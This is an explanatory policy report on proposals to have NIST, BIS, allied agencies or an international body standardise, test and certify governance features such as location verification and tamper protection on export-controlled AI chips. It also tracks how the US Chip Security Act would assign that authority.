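# Proposals to have NIST or allied agencies certify governance features on AI chips

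## What would it mean to certify a governance feature on an AI chip?

AI chips are processors designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Data centres use the most powerful ones by the thousand, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted which countries and companies may have them. Since 2023, think tanks, researchers and members of Congress have proposed that the restricted chips include features that help enforce these restrictions, such as a check that a chip is still in the country its maker sold it to. A governance feature, which the technical literature calls a hardware-enabled mechanism, is a secure component in the chip, or in its attached hardware and firmware (the low-level software that runs a device), that helps enforce or verify a rule.

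A governance feature on an AI chip is useful to an export official only if it works even when the chip's owner does not want it to. The official cannot judge that by looking at the chip, and could instead rely on certification, a formal statement by a responsible body that a product has passed tests against a published standard. Several proposals would assign part of the certification work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), other US agencies or allied governments.

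NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) are both part of the US Commerce Department, but BIS is the regulator. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains that they cover exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country. NIST develops measurement methods and security standards, including FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for cryptographic modules (the components that hold keys and encrypt data), which has four increasing levels of security. NIST can therefore help define what a secure chip is, but BIS decides whether that chip may be exported to a particular country.

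### What the controls cover and what BIS cannot see

The controls are meant to limit the computing power that companies with headquarters in China can obtain for frontier AI models, both military and civilian, according to Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS issued the first controls in October 2022, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened them a year later. BIS has since loosened some controls and added others. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse exports to China of chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, and began to review applications case by case. In November, its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion,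 meaning onward shipment to a forbidden buyer.

Goods under US export control carry classification numbers, and two matter most for AI. Category 3A090 covers advanced chips and some of the high-bandwidth memory used with them. Category 4A090 covers computers and other equipment that contain such chips. BIS draws the boundary mainly by total processing performance, a measure of arithmetic speed. Here, "covered chip" means anything inside that boundary.

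Exporters and Commerce officials have no reliable way to learn who holds a covered chip after export or how they use it, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Enforcement relies on the Entity List, a register of blacklisted organisations that exporters check their buyers against. A smuggler can set up a shell company online within hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. In one reported case, a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. The inspectors had seen real chips in the right place, so they would have had to inspect again later to discover that the chips were gone.

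CNAS argues that because BIS cannot tell one holder from another, it applies licence requirements to every shipment of chips above a certain performance, which covers many harmless buyers. The November 2026 rule responds by requiring data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to do more due diligence on who owns and controls their customers. Another approach is to have the chip itself supply evidence. BIS showed interest in this in 2023, when it invited proposals for hardware that would limit the training of large AI models and raised the possibility of exempting chips that carried it. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give the Secretary of Commerce authority to monitor the use of chips after export.

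### The features and the parts they rest on

Location verification requires the least from the chip's owner. Servers in known places send the chip a message, the chip signs and returns it, and the delay sets an upper limit on how far the chip is from each server. That may be enough to show that the chip is not in China.

Under an operating licence, sometimes called an offline licence, a chip needs a digital key to work normally. The key covers a set period of use or a set amount of computation. When it runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its operator obtains another. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which each key carries its issuer's signature, a serial number and the identity of a single chip. An operator cannot forge a key, reuse it or share it among chips, so long as the chip's own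 checks work. Intel already sells something similar to unlock functions on its processors. An operating licence is separate from an export licence, which is a government's permission to ship goods.

Other proposals limit the links between chips. Training the largest models takes thousands of chips that exchange data at high speed, so a buyer whose chips cannot link up in large numbers can use them only for smaller work. The maker could ship a fixed group of chips with fast connections inside the group and slow ones to everything outside it. Alternatively, each chip could have a cap on how many other chips it connects to, which only a regulator or another trusted party could raise.

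Metering means counting what a chip does, such as the clock cycles it runs, the arithmetic operations it performs, the data it moves to memory, and the energy it draws. A regulator could use these counts to learn whether a customer had run a training job above a reporting threshold, without seeing the model or the data. An operating licence that expires after a certain amount of work also needs a meter.

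These features rely on the same few parts. A security module is a small dedicated processor that checks whether the chip's firmware is genuine and up to date. In the architecture that CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes, the module blocks the chip from operating if the check fails. Remote attestation uses a signed message to let a distant party confirm the chip's identity and the firmware it runs. Protection against tampering surrounds both. Tamper-evident hardware shows traces of interference, tamper-resistant hardware makes interference hard, and tamper-responsive hardware reacts to it, for example by erasing its keys.

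Versions of most of these parts are already widely used. They keep unauthorised applications off iPhones, and Google uses them to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips verify their firmware and block a return to older versions, although CNAS doubts that these protections would stop someone with physical access to the chip.

Location verification depends heavily on keeping the private key with which the chip signs its messages secret. An owner who extracted that key and loaded it into a second device could keep the device in Malaysia to answer every location check while the chip worked in China. Certifying location verification therefore largely means certifying that the owner cannot extract the key.

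### One chip, six jobs

A hypothetical American company designs a covered chip, the X1, with built-in location verification. It wants to sell ten thousand X1s to a data-centre operator in Malaysia and hopes the feature will count in its favour at BIS.

Before anyone can test the X1, someone has to write a standard. It must specify how precisely the check locates a chip, how often the chip must answer, how well the hardware must protect the key, and what happens after attempted tampering. Without a standard, each company decides for itself what its feature should achieve, and BIS cannot compare their claims. CNAS, for example, suggests more favorable export terms for chips with "secure location verification", but "secure" has no settled meaning there until someone defines it.

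A laboratory then needs equipment to attack the chip, such as electron microscopes to image its circuits and ion beams to alter them. Accreditation is official recognition that a laboratory is competent to do this work. If nobody is responsible for accrediting laboratories, the maker of the X1 can look for the least demanding one, and BIS cannot easily tell.

Evaluation is the testing itself, and the January 2026 rule gives a partial precedent. It requires a third-party laboratory to check every shipment to China before it leaves the United States, though the laboratory may test a sample of its own choosing. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in any party to the deal. The tests measure processing speed, memory bandwidth and capacity, and the bandwidth of links to other chips. A BIS press release describes them as verifying "performance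 and security", but the published rule refers to performance specifications, technical capabilities and functions, and the measures it names are all of performance. A technician can measure bandwidth by running the chip as its designers intended, but evaluating the X1's location check requires the laboratory to try to extract the key, as a smuggler would, because otherwise BIS has to rely on the maker's word.

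A responsible body uses the laboratory's report to decide whether the X1 meets the standard and, if it does, issues a certificate. The certificate has to name the exact model and firmware version, since a change in either may undo the result. Without this step, the test report has no authority behind it, and each licensing officer must interpret it afresh. The January 2026 rule uses "certification" in a different sense, to mean the exporter's own declarations to BIS, for instance that American customers will not have to wait for their chips. Those declarations are promises by an interested party, whereas a product certificate is supposed to be independent of the seller.

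The certificate covers only part of what BIS must then consider when it decides on the export licence. The November 2026 rule restricts exports to data centres, wherever they are, that provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with headquarters in China, other countries under a US arms embargo, or Macau. That is somewhat under 600 chips at the performance ceiling of the January rule. Ten thousand X1s could stay in Malaysia and pass every location check while a Chinese firm used them over the internet to train models. Location checks also don't show who owns the buyer, which matters because, as BIS (2026) explains in guidance from May, a licence requirement can depend on where a buyer or its parent company has its headquarters, even if the buyer operates elsewhere. An officer who assumed the certificate settled these questions would be worse off than one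 who had no certificate. But if BIS gives the certificate no weight, chip makers lose much of their reason to pay for one.

The last job is withdrawing certificates. Suppose that two years later a researcher publishes a way to read the X1's private key. Somebody must receive the finding, judge whether the chip still meets the standard, suspend the certificate if it does not, and tell BIS. A firmware flaw may be fixable, since a security module can refuse to run the chip until its operator installs the repaired version. But the laboratory did not test that version, so the certifying body must decide how much to retest. A flaw in the silicon lasts for the life of the chip, which O'Gara and colleagues put at around three years. Unless some body has the duty to withdraw certificates, the X1's will remain in force after the chip stops meeting the standard, and BIS may go on approving shipments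 because of it.

### Secure against whom?

The whole sequence depends on a threat model, which describes the attacker the product must withstand, including that attacker's skill, money and physical access. Most work on chip security has aimed to protect the user from thieves and spies. With governance features, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, the user may be the attacker, and may have the chip in hand for months. They want researchers to retest even components already in commercial use, because the designers had other attackers in mind. A certificate that a component earned in its old role may therefore be weak evidence of its security in the new one.

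CNAS's January 2024 report distinguishes three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very keen to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very heavily and do not care if they are discovered. The report uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to defeat the mechanism, including companies evading regulation as well as hostile states.

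The X1 might deserve a certificate for one of these settings but not another. A large cloud company in an allied country, with contracts and a reputation to lose, probably belongs in the first, where sound firmware and ordinary key protection could be enough. The Malaysian shell company belongs in the second. It tried hard to deceive inspectors, which suggests that it cared about being discovered. Tamper-evident hardware is useful against such a buyer, and CNAS considers it potentially sufficient where occasional physical inspections are possible. In the third setting, a state-backed laboratory has the chips and the means to keep them. Evidence of tampering won't deter it, because it will accept broken seals and some ruined chips if it eventually gets the key. The hardware therefore has to resist the attack or respond to it. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and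 four years to reach adequate hardware security.

The cost of attacking a chip also changes over time. O'Gara and colleagues note that electron microscopes and ion-beam tools are getting cheaper and that methods for extracting secrets from a chip's physical behaviour keep improving. A chip certified to resist, say, a million-dollar attack would therefore become cheaper to break each year, even though the chip itself had not changed.

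The damage from a successful attack also depends on the feature. With location verification, a thief who extracts one key can disguise only one chip and must start again on the next, unless the method is easy to repeat. Limits on links are more fragile. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could bridge clusters that are supposed to be separate, passing just enough data to train one model across both. The same grade of tamper resistance could therefore be adequate for the X1's location check but too weak for a cap on its connections, so a certificate would have to state which of the two the laboratory had tested.

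## Which jobs have think tanks and researchers proposed for NIST and other agencies?

Most proposals would have NIST write or assemble the standard that a chip like the X1 must meet, and would leave the export licence to Commerce or BIS. They give much less detail about the steps in between, when a laboratory tests the chip and somebody vouches for the result. Only one proposal described here would create a certificate, which BIS would issue with advice from NIST.

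### A working group led by NIST

In a January 2024 CNAS report, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed a security module for every high-end AI chip. They wanted the White House to issue an executive order creating an interagency working group, led by NIST, to get governance features into every data-centre AI chip under export control. Staff would come from the Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, the National Science Foundation and the intelligence agencies, and a panel from industry and universities would help direct the standards and research.

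NIST would also work with government funders such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to coordinate research that chip companies do not need to do themselves. One proposed example is a tamper-proof enclosure, which a specialist laboratory could develop for the whole industry. To support such projects, NIST would publish technical standards and reference implementations, working examples that any company can adopt. If a standard required the X1's designers to make their key resist extraction, a reference implementation would give them one way to do it.

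Aarne, Fist and Withers asked Commerce to decide which features a chip needs for each destination, based on threat models for each export setting and with help from the intelligence agencies and Homeland Security. For example, NIST could define several grades of key protection, and Commerce could choose the grade required for a chip bound for Malaysia. Commerce would promise chip firms future access to export markets if they built the features in, which would give them a reason to pay for the development.

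The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, would test the chips through red-teaming exercises, in which specialists try to defeat a product as an enemy would, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The proposed first step is a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of AI chips already on sale. The Commerce Department would vary its licences by destination and by a chip's features, so that officials could try the features in easier settings before relying on them in harder ones. The State and Commerce Departments would discuss common policies and standards with allies, above all Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, because of their place in the chip supply chain.

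The CNAS recommendations assign the bug bounty programme to CISA but don't assign laboratory evaluation to any agency. Red-teaming and bug bounties are useful, but they are a poor substitute for evaluation, because a bounty hunter looks for any flaw that earns a reward, while an evaluation laboratory works through a fixed set of requirements and reports on each. A licensing officer could therefore learn that no one had reported a way to break the X1 without knowing whether anyone competent had tried.

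Ten days after the CNAS report, RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), a working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues that introduced the term "hardware-enabled mechanism". Its subtitle refers to technical solutions that would exempt chips from categories 3A090 and 4A090, a possibility that BIS had raised three months earlier. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of twenty such mechanisms, one of RAND's ideas is that Nvidia's H100 already has the kind of counters that metering needs, and a designer could add logic that caps the counts at a maximum set by a licence.

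RAND's paper is also a source for the fixed group of linked chips described earlier, and for the idea that creating an operating licence might require several parties, including governments and companies, to agree. Such a requirement would spread control over a chip's use, but it would not settle who tests the chip. Ansari and CNAS both draw on the paper for its designs, not for how to divide work among agencies. Ansari also considers the existing counters the weakest basis for metering against a hostile owner, because firmware can access them and Nvidia designed them for debugging. An evaluator would therefore have to check whether the counts are accurate in normal use and whether an owner can falsify them.

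### From new standards to existing ones

In December 2024, Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri asked NIST, in a CNAS working paper on the chip supply chain, to collect existing standards, identify where they fall short for governance features in different operating environments, and fill the gaps. Their starting points included FIPS 140-3 and Caliptra, an open industry specification for protecting chips at the hardware level. NIST would work with chip and security firms, international standards bodies, and the National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC), a public-private research consortium. Their recommendations do not include the NIST-led working group.

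This is a more modest job than writing new standards from scratch. The goal was a common reference point that regulations could cite, so that BIS could name a NIST standard in an export rule instead of writing the engineering requirements itself. Commerce would still choose which features exempt a chip from new restrictions.

The December paper spreads the research more widely than the January report did. DARPA would take on high-risk projects, the Defense Department's Microelectronics Commons would build early prototypes, and the NSTC could run a "grand challenge" for secure designs. CISA keeps its role, but the paper now asks it only to "explore" bug bounties and red-teaming. It also suggests the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) as a partner for research and for finding vulnerabilities, which would give an allied agency part of the technical work but no authority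 to approve chips.

In early 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public for ideas for an AI Action Plan. In *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research nonprofit, proposed an earlier step, in which NIST would work with industry to identify hardware features that could support export enforcement. This work would include commissioning a feasibility study of location verification and creating a pilot registry of chips within the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

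The study would come before any standard, since a standard for a location check is of little use if the check cannot work. Because a certificate for the X1 covers the model, BIS would still need the registry to know which individual chips should be responding to location checks from Malaysia. IAPS also wanted BIS to lead an anti-smuggling task force with members from the intelligence community and the Departments of Justice, State and Homeland Security. It does not list NIST as a member.

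The Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, answered the same request a day later. IFP (2025) proposed that NIST collect AI hardware security standards and fill the gaps, nearly the same job CNAS had proposed for it in December. The NSTC would get its member companies to agree on standard fixes for weaknesses that affect whole systems. DARPA or the Microelectronics Commons would offer a prize for enclosures that resist tampering without slowing the chip much. BIS would set the conditions under which chips with such features could be exported more freely.

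The July 2025 Action Plan called for exploring location verification. It gave the task to Commerce, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council, working with industry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls Creative Enforcement* (2025). Commerce includes both NIST and BIS, and the assignment left open which of them would do the work. An IAPS researcher suggested that even the exploration stage could involve working with Nvidia to prove the idea on its chips in high-risk countries. Such a trial could show that the check works in the field, but Nvidia would be helping to test its own product.

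NIST has continued its general work on chip security. Its hardware security programme plans to provide measurements and reference data to support the testing and certification of semiconductors. NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* covers a January 2026 meeting where industry, universities and government discussed priorities for the whole semiconductor industry.

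### A certificate from BIS

Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (rebuilding.tech, undated) comes closest to proposing a certification scheme. Burga wrote it while BIS's January 2025 "AI diffusion" rule was in force. That rule let a company in most countries receive up to 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence. Burga proposed cutting the limit to 200 in places suspected of smuggling, unless the chips had a new "High Security" certification from BIS. BIS has since abandoned the rule, so the certification would have to be tied to another provision, but the procedure would still work.

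The maker of the X1 would apply once, and if BIS and its partner agencies decided that the chip met the security requirements, their approval would cover every identical chip. A chip with a different design would need its own application, although BIS could speed up its review if it had already approved the same mechanism. Burga modelled the procedure on an existing licence exception under which BIS reviews each shipment, but he wanted a single approval because reviewing each shipment had proved cumbersome for officials and companies.

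His draft rule requires the maker to show one of two things. The first is that BIS and the exporter can easily and regularly check, for instance every month, that the chip has not reached a forbidden destination. For this check, the draft emphasizes avoiding false negatives, in which a chip appears to be somewhere permitted but is not. The second is that the features make the chip much less useful for purposes such as training powerful dual-use models, especially if someone moves it to a forbidden place. In either case, the features must resist or reveal tampering and be hard to defeat, for example by requiring effort that rises in proportion to the number of chips attacked. The X1 would fail that test if a single software trick could disguise all ten thousand chips in Malaysia.

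These requirements are goals rather than a full technical standard. Burga argues that BIS would struggle to write precise specifications for features that do not yet exist, so it should state what it wants and let companies decide how to achieve it. He makes an exception for better-understood features, such as location checks based on signal delay, for which a fixed test might work. The drawback of this flexibility is that a laboratory would have no agreed list of attacks to try.

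Burga describes BIS as chronically short of money and staff, and unlikely to manage the evaluations on its own. He would therefore have the chip companies prove that their features work, while NIST and the Defense Department give BIS technical help. The companies could hire independent evaluators, commission red teams, offer bug bounties, follow existing security standards where these apply, or introduce a feature gradually and watch how it performs.

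This is a sensible way to share the cost, but it lets the applicant choose and pay the evaluators of its own product. The draft has no provision for accrediting them. BIS could adopt the January 2026 rule's ban on laboratories with a financial interest in the deal, and have NIST or another body accredit the evaluators.

Under the proposal, exporters would have to report immediately any evidence that someone was successfully tampering with a certified chip, and BIS could revoke the certificate if the mechanism no longer met the requirements. The draft does not settle what should happen to certified chips that are already abroad. Burga considers the risk acceptable because his scheme tightens the limit for uncertified chips and keeps the old limit for certified ones, so even if a certificate turned out to be worthless, the controls would be no looser than before. That argument would fail if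 BIS used certificates to relax existing controls. Burga also advises against relying on such mechanisms for exports to China or Russia.

### Standards that rival governments could trust

ARIA had meanwhile commissioned a series of papers on a more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne et al., 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor. This "guarantee processor" would sit between the chip and the outside world, read the data and instructions passing in both directions, and sign statements about what the chip had done. It could also enforce rules, such as blocking large training jobs that lack a licence. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its signing key.

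Petrie and colleagues want governments to create demand for this technology. Export rules could require location checks, encryption and a response to tampering. FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, could require tamper protection and remote attestation in data centres, and agencies could ask for the same features when they buy chips for sensitive work. The last two measures would cover chips that never leave the United States, so makers would have customers for secure chips even if BIS offered no easier export terms. Petrie and colleagues note, however, that applicable standards often don't exist, for instance for tamper protection suited to AI chips. They ask policymakers to help develop such standards but don't name an agency to write them or to certify products.

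A later part of the series, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), does name a responsible body, though a new one. The paper considers chips that rival states would use to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. China would be unlikely to accept a certificate from the US Commerce Department for that purpose, or the United States one from Beijing, so the paper proposes an international body to standardise the design, oversee production, and keep a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres. The body would probably begin with an interim standard based on existing technology. For the permanent standard, it could review an existing design, develop a new one jointly, or have rival blocs each supply overlapping parts so that neither had to trust the other's work.

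A laboratory may find the X1's design secure, but the factory may still produce chips that differ from it, by accident or because someone has interfered. Aarne and Petrie's plan for overseeing production addresses this problem, which the American proposals largely pass over. Every guarantee processor would be tested by a party other than its manufacturer, ideally the international body, several member states or both. Testers would also examine a small random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, much more closely. They would feed the devices unexpected inputs, try to set off the tamper response, and image the chips to compare them with the approved design.

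If an attacker slips *n* compromised devices into production and inspectors sample a fraction *p* of all devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one compromised device is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Aarne and Petrie calculate that sampling one device in a thousand gives a 63 per cent chance of detection if 1,000 devices are compromised. If only 100 are compromised, the chance is about 10 per cent. Sampling is therefore a better defence against a large smuggling scheme than against someone who needs a few altered chips. Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful AI model from the protected system might require only one, so they combine sampling with cameras, inspectors at the factory and random assignment of devices to customers.

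Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, who also wrote for the series, have proposed a smaller organisation for the first stage. Their IFP paper, *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, calls for either a DARPA-style programme or a focused research organisation, a nonprofit set up to solve one technical problem in a fixed period. With about $30 million over three years, the organisation would build a prototype and get chip makers and cloud companies to agree on industry standards. Those companies would then take over production. Ammann and Dalrymple want the designs to be open so that independent researchers can examine them. They do not say who would certify the companies' products.

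### Who would do what

The table covers the proposals that assign part of the work to named bodies. An empty cell means the proposal names nobody for that job.

| Proposal | Standard | Evaluation | Certificate | Adversarial testing | Licence decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, January 2024 | NIST | | | CISA | Commerce |
| CNAS, December 2024 | NIST, with industry, the NSTC and standards bodies | | | CISA, to explore | Commerce |
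| IAPS, March 2025 | NIST, but only to identify useful features | | | | |
| IFP, March 2025 | NIST, with industry; NSTC for system-level fixes | | | | BIS |
| rebuilding.tech, 2025 | BIS, as security goals | Chip firms, which may hire evaluators; NIST and Defense assist BIS | BIS, with partner agencies | Chip firms | BIS, through a licence exception |
| Aarne and Petrie, 2025 | New international body | International body, member states or both | | Outside researchers, on sample devices | |
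| IFP, research programme | DARPA-style programme or research organisation, with industry | | | | |

No proposal in the table covers the whole sequence from standard to withdrawal. Burga's comes closest, but it sets goals rather than a full standard and doesn't provide for accrediting evaluators. None of the seven would have NIST or an allied agency issue certificates. A government that wanted NIST standards and an independent certificate would have to combine parts of several proposals and find a body to accredit the evaluators.

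### Why NIST, and why perhaps another body

Researchers who choose NIST rely mainly on its experience and its standing with industry. IFP cites NIST's long leadership in hardware security standards. CNAS's January 2024 report presents it as a suitable lead for an effort that needs government and chip companies to work together for years. IAPS adds that BIS needs help from technical agencies to stop smuggling and find technical loopholes. It also cites encryption as a field where US government frameworks later spread through industry.

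IFP gives more detailed reasons when it discusses the AI Safety Institute, which NIST set up to test AI models. NIST can hire flexibly, pays well by government standards, has industry's trust and specialises in measurement. IFP offers these as reasons for testing models there, but they would also help with chips. It also warns that national security is not the focus of NIST's mission, and it expects the institute to drift towards general guidelines without a strong demand from the White House. A chip programme could drift in the same way, and BIS could not use voluntary guidelines to determine whether the X1 had passed.

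O'Gara and colleagues expect governments to be better placed than companies to insist on strong safety standards, because competition pushes companies to release products quickly. This is an argument for public oversight of AI development in general, and it is not a reason to choose NIST over any other agency.

The apparent agreement on NIST should carry limited weight because a small group of people wrote the proposals. Fist helped write both CNAS reports and also worked at IFP. Burga co-wrote the December report before he drafted the BIS certificate, and Aarne helped write the first CNAS report and the flexHEG papers. In the recommendations described here, none of them systematically compares NIST with the alternatives.

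Each alternative has an advantage that NIST lacks. BIS can attach legal consequences to a certificate, although Burga acknowledges that it would need help to judge the engineering. A DARPA-style programme could concentrate money and engineers on building a prototype, which Ammann and Dalrymple consider more urgent than a conventional round of research grants. But the programme would end after a few years, and someone would still have to maintain the certificates.

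Foreign governments would have the most reason to trust an international body. Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG, and its predecessor published DES. Aarne and Petrie propose that experts from mutually distrustful countries review a design together and demand a reason for every choice in it. They expect hidden weaknesses to be even harder to spot in physical defences than in cryptography, because designing such defences is a less established science. Allied governments would therefore have good reason to ask to help write any NIST standard on tamper resistance before relying on it.

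## Whom would the bills in Congress put in charge?

The Chip Security Act, the main bill in Congress on checking where exported chips go, would leave the decisions to the Secretary of Commerce. Unlike the think tanks' proposals, it does not give NIST a role, though NIST is part of the Commerce Department and could still receive some of the work. The version that Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered in June 2026 does not name NIST or any testing laboratory, and it does not provide for a product certificate.

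The bill's term "chip security mechanism" also covers measures other than hardware, including an auditor's visit to a data centre and a company's own statement that it still has its chips. An exporter could therefore comply without any feature that a laboratory could test.

### One official, changing requirements

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (S. 1705) on 8 May 2025, and Representative Huizenga and seven cosponsors from both parties introduced a House bill of the same name (H.R. 3447) a week later. Both bills would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. Each bill's title describes the Secretary's task as to "issue standards", but the word "standards" does not appear in the provisions. The main difference is that Cotton's bill would have Commerce work with the Defense Department on a later study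 of stronger features, while Huizenga's would leave that study to Commerce alone.

The study was to include "workload verification", meaning checks on what a chip computes, and ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. The second item could have led to operating licences. Both items were gone by August 2025, when Huizenga drafted the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) to attach the Act to that year's defence bill. The amendment also stated that it did not require a "kill switch". Members who want mandatory operating licences would therefore need a separate bill.

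Most of the August changes had first appeared in a draft substitute for the *Chip Security Act* dated 15 July 2025. That draft gave Commerce a year instead of 180 days and listed several ways to comply, one of which was an electronic location check. The August text was unfinished and contained a bracketed question about what record of exported chips Commerce was supposed to keep. It also made the report on the study of stronger features due after one year, although Commerce had two years to complete the study.

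On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of Huizenga's Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In the committee's statement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga said the bill had benefited from the administration's technical assistance and industry feedback. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's select committee on China, praised it for "implementing location verification".

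*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee text's main requirement, "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". A location check is one way to provide this, but an exporter might also satisfy Commerce with inspections. The committee text also added the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy as officials Commerce must consult.

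Huizenga's next version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), was dated 28 June and written for the fiscal 2027 defence bill. It weakened the committee text in two places. The committee text required verification "to the maximum extent practicable", but the amendment requires it only as far as is consistent with recommendations that Commerce itself will make. The committee text also required the final rule to make companies report failed checks to BIS, whereas under the amendment the rule "may" do so.

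| Text | Who decides, and whom they consult | Deadlines after enactment | Permitted mechanisms | Proof required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 1705, May 2025 | Secretary of Commerce; works with Defense on later features | 180 days for the requirement; 1 year for a study of further features | Software, firmware, hardware or physical | Location verification |
| H.R. 3447, May 2025 | Secretary of Commerce; no other department named | Same as S. 1705 | Same as S. 1705 | Location verification |
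| Draft substitute, July 2025 | Secretary of Commerce; the public and agencies the Secretary chooses, on later features | 1 year for the requirement; 2 years for the study | Audits, company "certifications", location pings, others the Secretary accepts | Location verification; "significant confidence" for the other mechanisms |
| Defence-bill amendment, August 2025 | Same as July 2025 | Same as July 2025 | Same as July 2025 | A mechanism that "permits location verification"; same test for other mechanisms |
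| Committee text, March 2026, as quoted by Rehman | Secretary of Commerce; State, Defense and Energy | 1 year for the requirement and final rule; 2 years for the study | About four options, including audits and location pings | Reliable verification of whether a chip was diverted |
| Defence-bill amendment, June 2026 | Secretary of Commerce; State, Defense and Energy | 210 days for a report; 270 for a proposed rule; 1 year for the requirement and final rule; 2 years for the study | Audits, company "attestations", location pings, others the Secretary accepts | Reliable verification of whether a chip was diverted; "significant confidence" for other mechanisms |

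The Secretary of Commerce would consult the other departments, but they could not veto the Secretary's decisions. If the Defense Department thought a location check was too easy to fool, the Secretary could still accept it.

### The route through the defence bill

Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, every year for more than half a century, so members often attach other bills to it. In July 2026, Senate leaders planned to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports to their version, according to *Tech: Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that China's government denounced the plan. The House passed its version, H.R. 8800, on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities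 included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*.

Leaders of the two chambers then negotiated a common text. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed, and cites a Bloomberg report that they could release the package within days. As of 4 December, the Act therefore had the backing it needed to enter the defence bill, but it was not yet law and its final wording could still differ from the June text.

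The other two bills would divide authority differently. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other sales of advanced chips. Congress could stop an export that BIS was ready to approve, no matter how well the chip had done in tests. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, which is a separate issue from the security of the chips.

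Many technology companies oppose all three bills, but Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, that the tracking was feasible, according to an MIT Technology Review story summarised by Newsroom America.

### One year from enactment to requirement

The June 2026 amendment would have Commerce begin an assessment on the day the Act became law. The department would identify possible mechanisms, estimate their costs and recommend a technically feasible set that could detect smuggling without endangering American leadership in technology. It would have to consult the public, chip companies, and experts in hardware security and export compliance. Within 210 days, the Secretary would report to Congress on the mechanisms Commerce planned to require.

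A proposed rule would be due after 270 days, and the final rule after a year. By then, the Secretary would also have to require a mechanism for every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. If the president signed the defence bill in late December 2026, the report would be due in July 2027, the proposed rule in September, and the final rule and the requirement in December.

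This schedule leaves little time for certification. Chip makers would learn the proposed requirements about three months before they took effect. In that time the maker of the X1 might update its firmware, but it could hardly wait for a new standard, find an accredited laboratory and complete a serious attempt to extract the chip's key. The Secretary could accept a certificate issued under an existing standard or, more simply, approve a mechanism without a certificate.

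The June text also limits the first requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. This protects companies from an order to install technology that does not yet exist. It also means that the first rule would have to rely on protection that chips could already offer in December 2026, even if researchers developed something better during the year.

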